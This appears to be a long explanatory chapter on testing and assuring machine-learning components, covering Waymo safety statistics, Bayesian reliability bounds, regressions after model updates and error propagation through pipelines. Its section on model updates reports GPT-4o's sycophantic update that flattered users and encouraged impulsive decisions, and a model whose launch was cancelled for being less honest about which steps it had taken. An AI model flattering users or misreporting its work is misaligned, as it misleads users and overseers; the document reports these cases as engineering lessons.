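Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, which is almost the minimum distance. But at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle in September 2025 and fell, and another car then hit the motorcyclist. The benchmark for human drivers includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so this one counts too. Allowing for one death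 raises the minimum to about 435 million miles.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. It has plenty for more common events. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies that roughly 58 were expected and 3 occurred. Chance could produce a count of 3 even if the true rate were nearly three times the observed one, but the reduction would still be about 85% if the estimate for human drivers is right.

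The benchmark is the weaker part of the calculation. Waymo compiled it from police reports in the areas where its cars operate and added an estimate for unreported injury crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out motorways, that these areas get almost no snow, and that the analysis can't adjust for some factors, such as the time of day.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). In Austin, though, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic.

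A statistical claim also depends on what counts as a failure. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Counting every crash suits a comparison with human drivers, but it is less useful for judging whether the driving software made a mistake.

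Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars in 2016, while Waymo now has more than 4,000 and added 50 million miles in the three months to June. Most of its miles presumably came after it opened the service to the public in October 2020, so the evidence on serious injuries arrived after release. The new figures are consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument that cars could not drive enough miles before release.

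### Using evidence from before the tests

Bayesian inference lets a team use what it already knows, which the formula for *n* does not. It starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, and when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior they choose.

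Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks the assessor for less. For the vehicle it would go as follows:

1. The assessor names a target well below the limit, say a miss rate ε of 1 in 10,000, and states a confidence θ that the detector already meets it.
2. Many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests. If there are no misses, this prior puts probability θ exactly on the target and the rest just above the limit *p*.
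3. The assessor updates that prior with *n* tests without a miss:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The worst case is a detector whose true error rate is very close to the limit. If the rate is exactly at the limit, the detector is acceptable but less likely to get through a test run without an error than any other acceptable detector. Detectors that exceed the limit are hardest to catch when they exceed it only slightly.

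With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence required, the number of tests depends strongly on θ:

| Prior confidence that the detector meets the target | Tests without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The ordinary formula requires 2,995 tests, so prior evidence reduces the number only if the assessor is initially more than about 56% confident. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths when the target was a car 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million, and with 10% it rises to 476 million.

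Under this method, testing also can't support a claim stricter than the target. If the assessor has evidence only for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, no number of clean tests justifies a claim of 1 in 20,000, because the assessor began with no reason to believe the rate was any lower.

The reduction in testing depends on where the 90% prior confidence comes from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest drawing it from simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning. They observe that engineers cannot prove the design of the learned parts correct, although such proofs are a normal source of prior confidence in conventional systems. In the warehouse, a separately verified emergency stop could justify high prior confidence in the vehicle as a whole, but would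 add nothing to confidence in the detector. The assessor would therefore do better to make the claim about collisions than about people the detector misses.

### Correlated tests

Suppose the team films 60 people walking towards the vehicle and takes 50 pictures of each. The resulting 3,000 pictures, if the detector missed no one, would support the claim of 1 in 1,000 only if each picture were an independent test. Consecutive pictures of a worker in a grey coat are nearly identical, so a detector that misses her in one will probably miss her in the next. If all 50 pictures of a person always gave the same result, the team would have only 60 independent tests, and 60 tests without a miss support a limit of about 1 in 20.

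Real correlation is usually less extreme. A common correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pictures per person and ρ is the correlation between results for two pictures of the same person. With *m* = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 pictures count as about 278 independent ones.

Treating each encounter as one test removes this problem, but encounters can also depend on each other. For example, if a lamp fails, everyone who walks through that aisle for the rest of the week is in the dark. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives reasons to expect such dependence in all kinds of software. Inputs may stay for a while in a region where the program fails, conditions may gradually become more stressful, or one failure may corrupt the program's internal state and lead to others.

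One method extends conservative Bayesian inference by having the assessor state how much they doubt that the tests are independent. Assuming independence is safe in some scenarios but too optimistic in others. Each extra failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, even favourable tests eventually lower confidence that the system is reliable enough.

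They also found that, in some scenarios, a run without any failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. A plausible explanation is that a perfect run could come from a reliable system or from one that happened to face only easy conditions. A few isolated failures make the second possibility less likely, since they suggest that the tests included difficult conditions and that the system recovered.

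### Why the formula also binds conventional software

The formula applies to any component that a team judges only by running it, including the braking rule. Suppose the programmer wrote "closer than the threshold" where the requirement says "at or closer than the threshold". At top speed, the rule fails only when the distance is exactly 3 metres. If the tracker reports distances up to 10 metres in whole millimetres, 3 metres is one of about 10,000 possible values. A tester who tries 2,995 distances at random has a 74% chance of missing the fault.

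An engineer who reads the code finds the fault at once, or sees that the rule's behaviour changes at 3 metres and tests it at exactly that distance. Code analysis lets one test cover a whole range of inputs, but the team loses this advantage with the detector.

Conventional software's advantage is limited. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and either part of the description may be wrong. They thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they thought no problem yet qualified. A large conventional system that nobody fully understands needs about as many tests as the detector to support the same statistical claim. The advantage is greatest for short, simple components like the braking rule.

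### Repeated runs of a language model

Unlike the detector, which always gives the same output for the same picture, the language model that explains why a vehicle stopped may answer the same question differently from run to run. Its testers therefore have to allow for variation from both the choice of questions and the randomness in each run.

Suppose the team tests the model on 500 past stops and 90% of the explanations are right. The usual standard error, which measures how much such a result tends to vary by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points. The error bar extends about two standard errors on either side, giving 90% ± 2.6 points.

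Running every question five times produces 2,500 answers, but they are not worth 2,500 questions. Say the model always explains 80% of the stops correctly and gets the other 20% right half the time. The variance then splits into 0.04 from differences between questions and 0.05 from chance within them. Repetition reduces only the second part:

standard error = √[(0.04 + 0.05/*K*) / 500]

where *K* is the number of runs per question. With five runs the error bar shrinks to ± 2.0 points, and with unlimited runs it would still be about ± 1.8. Using 2,500 different questions once each would bring it down to ± 1.2.

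As before, testers need 2,995 correct explanations to support a claim that at most 1 in 1,000 is wrong. If a model that errs 7% of the time judges them, it would mark about 210 as wrong even if every explanation were right, and a person would have to recheck those.

### Success every time, or at least once

Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *q*, it succeeds in all of *k* attempts with probability *q*ᵏ, and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With *q* = 0.9 and eight attempts, the chance of succeeding every time is 43%, and the chance of succeeding at least once is almost 100%. The chance of at least one success matters when somebody can easily pick out the right answer, as a programmer can by running tests on several drafts. A customer service agent that changes bookings has to succeed every time, so the 43% is the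 relevant figure.

Two models can have the same average success rate but differ in how reliably they explain each stop. Suppose one model explains 80% of stops perfectly and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right, while another has a 90% chance of success on every stop. Both average 90%, but if each model tries every stop eight times, the first succeeds in all eight attempts on about 80% of stops and the second on only about 43%. The team could repair the first model by finding the difficult stops, whereas the second might fail on any stop.

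Yao and colleagues introduced the all-of-*k* measure for agents in *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle customer requests. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed fewer than half the tasks on average. In the retail part of the test, the chance that it completed a task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 14 models on two benchmarks for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They measured consistency between runs separately from accuracy, along with robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap between capability and reliability may have changed.

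Engineers can try to remove the variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable next piece of text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at this setting. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

The answers varied because a server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. When two continuations are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model ranks first. After the company rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model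 ran more slowly.

With that fix, a tester can run each question once, as with the detector's pictures, but the 2,995 tests must then use 2,995 different questions.

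## How one change invalidates earlier evidence

The team's 2,995 clean tests are evidence about one version of the detector. Engineers keep changing software after testing it, so they need to know which earlier results still hold.

If an engineer widens the margin in the braking rule from 1 metre to 1.2 metres, she has to redo only the tests that depend on the margin. Ordinary programming tools can list all the code that refers to it, so she can confirm that the charging software isn't affected.

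Suppose the team adds 2,000 pictures of wheelchair users to the training data. Training adjusts all the detector's weights together, so the new detector may respond differently to pictures with no wheelchair in them, and no tool can list which pictures are affected. Changing the model's inputs or training settings has the same effect. So does changing a language model's prompt (the instructions it receives with each request), even though its weights stay the same.

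Changes to conventional code aren't always local either. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) is the source of this example and the five mechanisms below. Its authors, all at Google, describe what they learned from running live systems, but they don't measure how often each problem occurs.

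### Entanglement

Sculley and colleagues sum up the entanglement between a model's inputs as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The model combines its inputs, so the weight that training gives to one depends on what the others contribute.

Take a very simple model that scores shapes on two measurements, how orange a shape is and how closely its outline resembles a person. In the training data, being a person has a correlation of 0.8 with orange and 0.6 with outline, and the two measurements have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If everything is on the same scale, the standard least-squares method gives the outline a weight of

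(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.27

If the team then removes the colour measurement, the weight on the outline rises to 0.6. The outline's influence has more than doubled even though the outline data hasn't changed, so the new model may classify a coat on a hook as a person when the old model did not.

If the two measurements had been uncorrelated, the weight would have been 0.6 both before and after the change. The slogan "changing anything changes everything" is therefore too strong as a general law. Sculley and colleagues argue, however, that inputs are never really independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph surely aren't.

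A classifier that learns new categories can also start getting old ones wrong, including cases where it was previously right and confident, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) tested a similar problem in language models by changing one fact in a model and then asking about connected facts, up to five links away, that the model had answered correctly before. Some of those answers became wrong, and changes to popular facts caused more errors. The test also included 50 unrelated questions, to distinguish these errors from a general decline.

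Splitting the work among several models only partly limits how much earlier evidence a change invalidates. Suppose a vehicle brakes if either of two detectors finds a person. In a test with 10,000 people, each detector misses 100, but both miss the same person in only 10 cases, so the vehicle misses 10 people. The team then retrains one detector, which now misses only 60 people, but the other detector also misses 30 of those, so the vehicle misses 30 people even though the retrained detector has improved.

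### Correction cascades

When a model almost solves a new problem, engineers may train a small second model to correct its output. Suppose a second warehouse has a polished floor, and the detector includes people's reflections in its boxes, making them about 11% too tall. The team trains a correction model that shortens every box by 10%.

Months later, somebody retrains the detector so that its boxes no longer include reflections. The correction model still shrinks the boxes, so they are now too short. Because the tracker estimates distance from a box's height, a person 2.7 metres away now appears to be 3 metres away. At top speed, the vehicle starts to brake 0.3 metres late, which uses up almost a third of its original one-metre margin.

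Sculley and colleagues warn that when models are stacked so that each corrects the one before it, the system can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse. They suggest teaching the original model to distinguish the cases it was built for from those the corrections handle, or building a separate model.

### Undeclared consumers

Other systems may use a model's output without the model's developers knowing. Suppose the detector writes its results to a log, and the building's lighting controller reads that log and dims any aisle that has been empty for ten minutes. The team retrains the detector to ignore more of the doubtful shapes. It now raises fewer false alarms, but it sometimes misses a person standing at the far end of an aisle, and the controller dims the lights while they are still there. Because the team doesn't know that the controller reads the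 log, it has no reason to test the lights after retraining.

Conventional programs also have undeclared consumers, and restricting access helps in both cases. But a conventional program can often be changed without altering its output, whereas retraining a model alters its outputs throughout.

### Unstable data dependencies

A model may also take inputs that someone else controls. Suppose the detector learns from pictures that the vehicle's camera has tinted yellow. If the camera's manufacturer later corrects the tint in a software update, the detector may get worse even though the pictures are better. Sculley and colleagues describe the same problem for any badly calibrated input that someone fixes without telling the model's users. A team can keep using a frozen copy of the old input, but the copy goes stale and someone has to maintain it.

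Even inputs that a model hardly needs can cause trouble. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of a company that replaces its product numbers and leaves both the old and the new ones in the model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, even though the model still relies on them for some products.

Thresholds set by hand also go out of date. Suppose the vehicle ignores boxes that score below 0.5. If the retrained detector gives a distant worker 0.45 where the old one gave 0.55, the vehicle stops reacting to him.

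### Feedback loops

In a direct feedback loop, a model influences its own future training data. For example, the vehicles might save storage by keeping only pictures in which the detector found someone. The detector missed the visitor in the grey coat, so her picture would never enter the training data. If the test pictures came from the same archive, hers would be missing from those too. Keeping some pictures at random would reduce the problem.

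In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. When the detector finds fewer people, the lighting controller dims more aisles, the pictures get darker, and the detector finds fewer people still. Testing a new detector on stored pictures can't reveal this, because they show the lighting that the old detector produced. Sculley and colleagues conclude that feedback makes a model's behaviour hard to predict before release.

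### Fifty new errors behind a better average

Suppose the detector is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test pictures. Retraining fixes 70 of those errors but makes the detector wrong on 50 pictures it used to get right.

| | Old detector right | Old detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector right | 9,850 | 70 | 9,920 |
| New detector wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The error rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, so the new detector passes any test of the average error rate that the old one passed. The change in the average depends only on the difference between the 70 errors fixed and the 50 introduced. Retraining would also leave 80 errors if it fixed 20 and introduced none, or if it fixed all 100 and introduced 80 new ones.

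The 50 new errors matter most if the pictures have something in common. Say 200 of the test pictures show people crouching, and the old detector missed 2 of them. If all 50 new errors are among these pictures, the new detector misses about a quarter of crouching people even though its overall score is higher.

Nobody has had a chance to work around the new errors either. If the warehouse has put up barriers where vehicles were known to miss people, it designed them for the old model's 100 errors. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes a way to measure this, as the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. Here it is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

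The improvement is also less certain than it looks. If fixes and breakages were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they gave different answers on 10.4%. If we assume that replacing one with the other fixes as many answers as it breaks, the replacement would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images without changing overall accuracy. A new detector with an error rate of 0.8% can have negative flips on at most 0.8% of cases, because each one is an error by the new model.

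The same thing happens with language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of those, at least 8% in every case. In another test, an older Qwen model correctly answered that the loudest animal is the blue whale, and its successor chose the howler monkey. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so it didn't cause these changes.

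*MUSCLE* (2024) reports a flip rate above 60% for the worst combination of update and task, and finds more flips where the average gain is small. The 60% figure should be read with some caution, because small changes can count as flips in tasks with continuous scores, such as summarising.

### How much of the evidence survives

The old results no longer count, but the team can reuse the labeled pictures and compare the two detectors on each one. A person who spends 30 seconds on each of the 120 pictures where the result changed will finish in an hour and see all 50 new errors.

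Rerunning only the cases most likely to break would take less work. Sheng and Lu tested several ways to predict these cases, including the model's confidence and how far the update had shifted its output. Some helped, but the best one varied with the task and the update, and the old model's low confidence didn't fully explain the flips. A team that retests only the doubtful cases will miss some flips. It also has to repeat tests with altered inputs, such as the darkened pictures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that an update can undo a model's resistance to small input changes on individual cases.

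Old test pictures become weaker evidence if the team uses them to improve the detector. Suppose engineers fixed the 70 errors by adding those pictures to the training data. The new detector's success on them then shows little about how it would perform on similar people in new pictures, and 0.8% is probably too optimistic. The team needs new pictures to support a new statistical claim.

For very small changes, the team can carry over part of an earlier claim. The new detector can miss someone only if the old one also missed that person or the two disagree, so

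new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the team has shown that the old detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000, and then moves it to a different processor. The team runs both versions on 30,000 new encounters and finds no disagreement, so the disagreement rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. The new miss rate is then at most 1.1 in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold, and the team doesn't have to label any of the new encounters. The method is much less useful after retraining. In the worked example, the detectors disagree on 120 pictures, or 1.2%, so the limit on the new miss rate would be 2.2%, far above the 0.8% that the team can measure directly.

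Engineers can also train the new model to break fewer cases. Yan and colleagues add a penalty for differing from the old model, with extra weight on images that the old model got right. In one experiment, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images and barely changed the new model's error rate (30.5% instead of 30.3%). Combining many models cut negative flips to 1.70% but required about 16 times as many weights. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) instead blend the old and new weights, which also reduces flips without losing the gain in accuracy. Some flips remain with all of these methods, so engineers still have to look for them.

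### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

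OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. The company's engineers often test many small adjustments to training separately and then combine them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training tries to raise. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

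If OpenAI is right, this was entanglement, and the ratings also created a feedback loop, because answers that pleased users shaped the next version of the model.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the evaluation results and the users' reactions. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage it.

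The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Fixing one behaviour in a model can make another worse. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a right answer when a user merely objects and correcting a wrong answer when a user supplies evidence. Training a model not to do the first can also make it less likely to do the second, so a team that tests only for sycophancy could conclude that the model has improved and miss the regression.

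### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers around Claude, its language model, that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks in 2025.

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made this worse, and at the peak two days later the error affected 16%.
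- On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of server caused Claude to insert occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code.
- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that chooses the next piece of text. They removed a workaround from December 2024, because they believed they had fixed its cause. The workaround had also been masking a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and Claude sometimes lost the most probable next piece of text altogether.

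The change of 29 August was to conventional code and may well have spread the load correctly, in which case an engineer who tested only the load spreading would have found nothing wrong. The compiler fault was even harder to trace, because it appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic says that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. This is plausible because an error bar of 2.6 points, as in the test on 500 past stops, is too wide to reveal a fault affecting 0.8% of requests, even if every affected request failed.

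A similar episode followed in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) again identifies three causes. On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On 26 March, they released code to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful. On 16 April, they added a prompt instruction that limited text between actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

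The forgetfulness bug got through human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Weeks of testing the word limit showed no regression. Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

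Outsiders can sometimes find such changes from their own records. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found.

OpenAI caught a more recent regression before release. In September 2026 it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had and hadn't taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Inc. Russia, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the new model was better at writing and at finishing complex tasks alone. An overall score could therefore have favoured it despite the drop in honesty.

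These cases show that the mechanisms operate in practice, but not how often. Companies publish reports like these when something goes wrong and rarely describe updates that caused no trouble.

### Parts that change at different speeds

Suppose the warehouse team retrains the detector every month, updates the vehicle's code every quarter and receives new camera software twice a year. That makes 18 changes a year, or one every 20 days on average. If a full retest takes four weeks, the next change will usually arrive before the team finishes.

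Teams building conventional software may change their code many times a day, but they can usually retest each change on its own. The warehouse team could group its changes and retest less often, but failures would then be harder to trace. If a release with ten changes fails, the cause could be any one of them or any combination, which makes 1,023 possibilities. OpenAI had this difficulty with GPT-4o.

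Different people also make the changes. Ozkaya describes data scientists who train the model, software engineers who build it into the system and operations staff who run it, each with their own assumptions. For instance, a model may perform poorly because its developers tested it on different computers from those it runs on. In interviews she and two colleagues held with practitioners, most of the mismatches between these assumptions concerned test cases and data.

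Horneman and colleagues recommend loosely coupled components, which engineers can replace separately. Loose coupling limits how much code has to change, but a new detector may still produce different bounding boxes from the old one, even if their format is exactly the same.

### When a supplier changes the model

Many teams use a hosted model, which they reach over the internet. The model runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier decides when to change it. If the warehouse's explanations come from such a model, the team's tests on 500 past stops are evidence about the version the supplier was running at the time of the tests.

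By early May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. A customer might have noticed only that the answers had become more flattering. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

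Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version, which protects them from planned changes to the weights. A fixed version wouldn't have prevented the faults of 2025, which made Claude's answers worse without changing its weights. Whether a change affects customers can also depend on how they reach the model. The Claude Code changes of 2026 didn't affect programs that called the model directly through Anthropic's API.

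The customer's main defence is to test the model regularly on a fixed set of questions with checked answers, even when nobody has announced a change. If the results shift, the customer still can't inspect the weights or the servers to find out why. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI told customers in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) only that it was investigating a potential issue with three of its services. Customers couldn't tell from the notice whether the model was giving worse answers or just responding slowly.

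## How errors pass from component to component

Components pass errors to each other while a system runs, so the system can fail even when nobody has changed it. A small error in the detector may grow into a serious one or disappear before it reaches the brakes.

### A visitor the tracker never reports

Suppose a visitor in a grey coat is standing in the aisle as the vehicle approaches at its top speed of 2 metres per second. The camera takes ten pictures a second, and the detector's scores for her repeat in the sequence 0.54, 0.52, 0.47. The vehicle ignores boxes that score below 0.5, so it ignores her box in every third picture.

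The tracker's programmers knew that the detector sometimes draws a box around a stack of pallets in a single picture. To prevent needless stops, they made the tracker report a person only after the detector draws a box in three consecutive pictures. The detector finds the visitor in 67% of pictures but never in three consecutive ones, so the tracker never reports her.

The braking rule therefore receives an empty list of people and leaves the brakes off, as its specification requires. It should have started braking 3 metres from her. A half-second delay, or five pictures, uses up its one-metre margin.

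If the programmers had let the tracker ignore gaps of one picture, the same flicker would have had no effect, but the vehicle might have stopped more often for pallets.

Programmers usually check data at the interface between components. Here, the check might confirm that the tracker sends a list every tenth of a second and that each distance is a number from 0 to 10 metres. An empty list has to pass, because the aisle is usually empty. A wrong distance can pass too. If a pallet hides the visitor's legs, the detector may draw a box around only her upper two thirds. The tracker estimates distance from the height of the box, so it places her 3.6 metres away when she is 2.4 metres away.

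Type and range checks reject impossible values, but they can't catch a plausible value that is wrong at that moment. A misaligned distance sensor causes the same problem in a conventional system, but its manufacturer can usually state how far off the readings may be, whereas nobody can list in advance the people an AI-based person detector will miss. A runtime guard could flag a person who vanishes from the middle of an aisle, but the team would have to verify the guard too.

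All three components could pass their own tests, since the detector's testers score single pictures and the tracker's testers probably feed it steady boxes. There are only 1,024 patterns of boxes and gaps over ten pictures, so the programmers could run the tracker on all of them and would find that some hide a person. To learn how often those patterns occur, the team needs the real detector's results on sequences of pictures, and new results each time the detector is retrained.

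The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers must allow for its errors in the rest of the system. Ordinary code such as the tracker therefore takes more work to verify. The Academies also warn that if a system uses a learned component to detect whether it is still within its operating conditions, that component will make errors too.

### Ten steps at 99%

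Engineers often estimate the reliability of a chain of steps by multiplying the steps' success probabilities. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure spoils the result, the chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

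Suppose the warehouse uses a language-model agent to reorder packing materials, a job that takes 50 steps. For the job to succeed 90% of the time, each step can fail at most about once in 475 attempts. To show this with 95% confidence for each step separately, the team would need 1,422 tests per step without a failure, or 71,100 in all. If the team tests the whole job instead, 29 successful runs in a row would support the 90% claim, but the team would learn little about which step is weakest.

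Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps fail independently. If they don't, 50 steps that each succeed on 99% of jobs could all succeed on anywhere from 50% to 99% of jobs. The figure is 50% if each step fails on a different 1% of jobs, and 99% if all the steps fail on the same 1%, perhaps because the stock list is unreadable.

When errors share a cause, a chain is therefore more reliable than the formula predicts, but backups are less reliable because two detectors are likely to miss the same people.

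A step may also succeed less often inside the chain than in its own tests. Testers often give each step tidy inputs, while in operation it receives whatever the previous step produced. If this lowers each step's success rate from 99% to 97%, a chain of ten steps succeeds 74% of the time instead of 90%.

Checking each step makes a long task more likely to succeed. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, all 50 steps of a task succeed about 60% of the time. If a check after each step catches 80% of the errors and the agent then corrects them, the failure rate per step falls to 0.2%, and all 50 steps succeed about 90% of the time. A second language model could do the checking, but it might overlook the same errors as the first.

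Later steps can also make an error harmless. A detector that finds a person in 99% of pictures has only a 0.24% chance of finding that person in all 600 pictures taken in a minute. The vehicle can still be safe if it has a tracker that bridges short gaps, because it then doesn't need a detection in every picture.

### When a better component makes the system worse

The correction model for the polished floor showed how improving one component can harm a system. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect of improving individual components in a photo-captioning system with three learned components. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model turned those words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a reranker chose the caption that fitted best.

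For 1,000 pictures, the researchers paid people online to correct one component's output by hand, to simulate improving that component. They then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had people rate the captions.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
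| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Most corrections helped, but correcting the activities (verbs such as "holding") slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, because the language model sometimes couldn't make a sensible sentence from the right verb. One result was "A woman holding an office". The drop is equivalent to 7 pictures in 1,000, so it could be due to chance.

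In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Removing "computer" from the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and generated a caption about a person instead.

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but improving the reranker helped more. The full set of corrections and ratings needed to learn this cost $1,850.

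Retraining the other components might have let them adapt to the better input, but Nushi and colleagues didn't try it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, retrained the other components in their system and still found harm. The system estimates depth from a pair of cameras and passes the result to a car detector and a pedestrian detector. The researchers lowered the depth model's test error from 1.28 to 1.21 by changing how they trained it, then retrained the detectors. They tried two detector designs and scored them by average precision, where 100 is perfect.

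| Detector | Score with old depth model | Score with better depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The losses for cars are only about one point, and a different training run might have changed them, but both designs lost about the same amount. Cars probably lost accuracy because most were far away, and the new depth model was less accurate for distant objects, though more accurate for nearby ones.

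The pedestrian scores covered only people within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. But the detectors had trained on people at every distance, and the noisier data about distant people probably interfered with learning. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the better depth model raised the scores from 30.5 to 34.2 and from 44.1 to 46.1.

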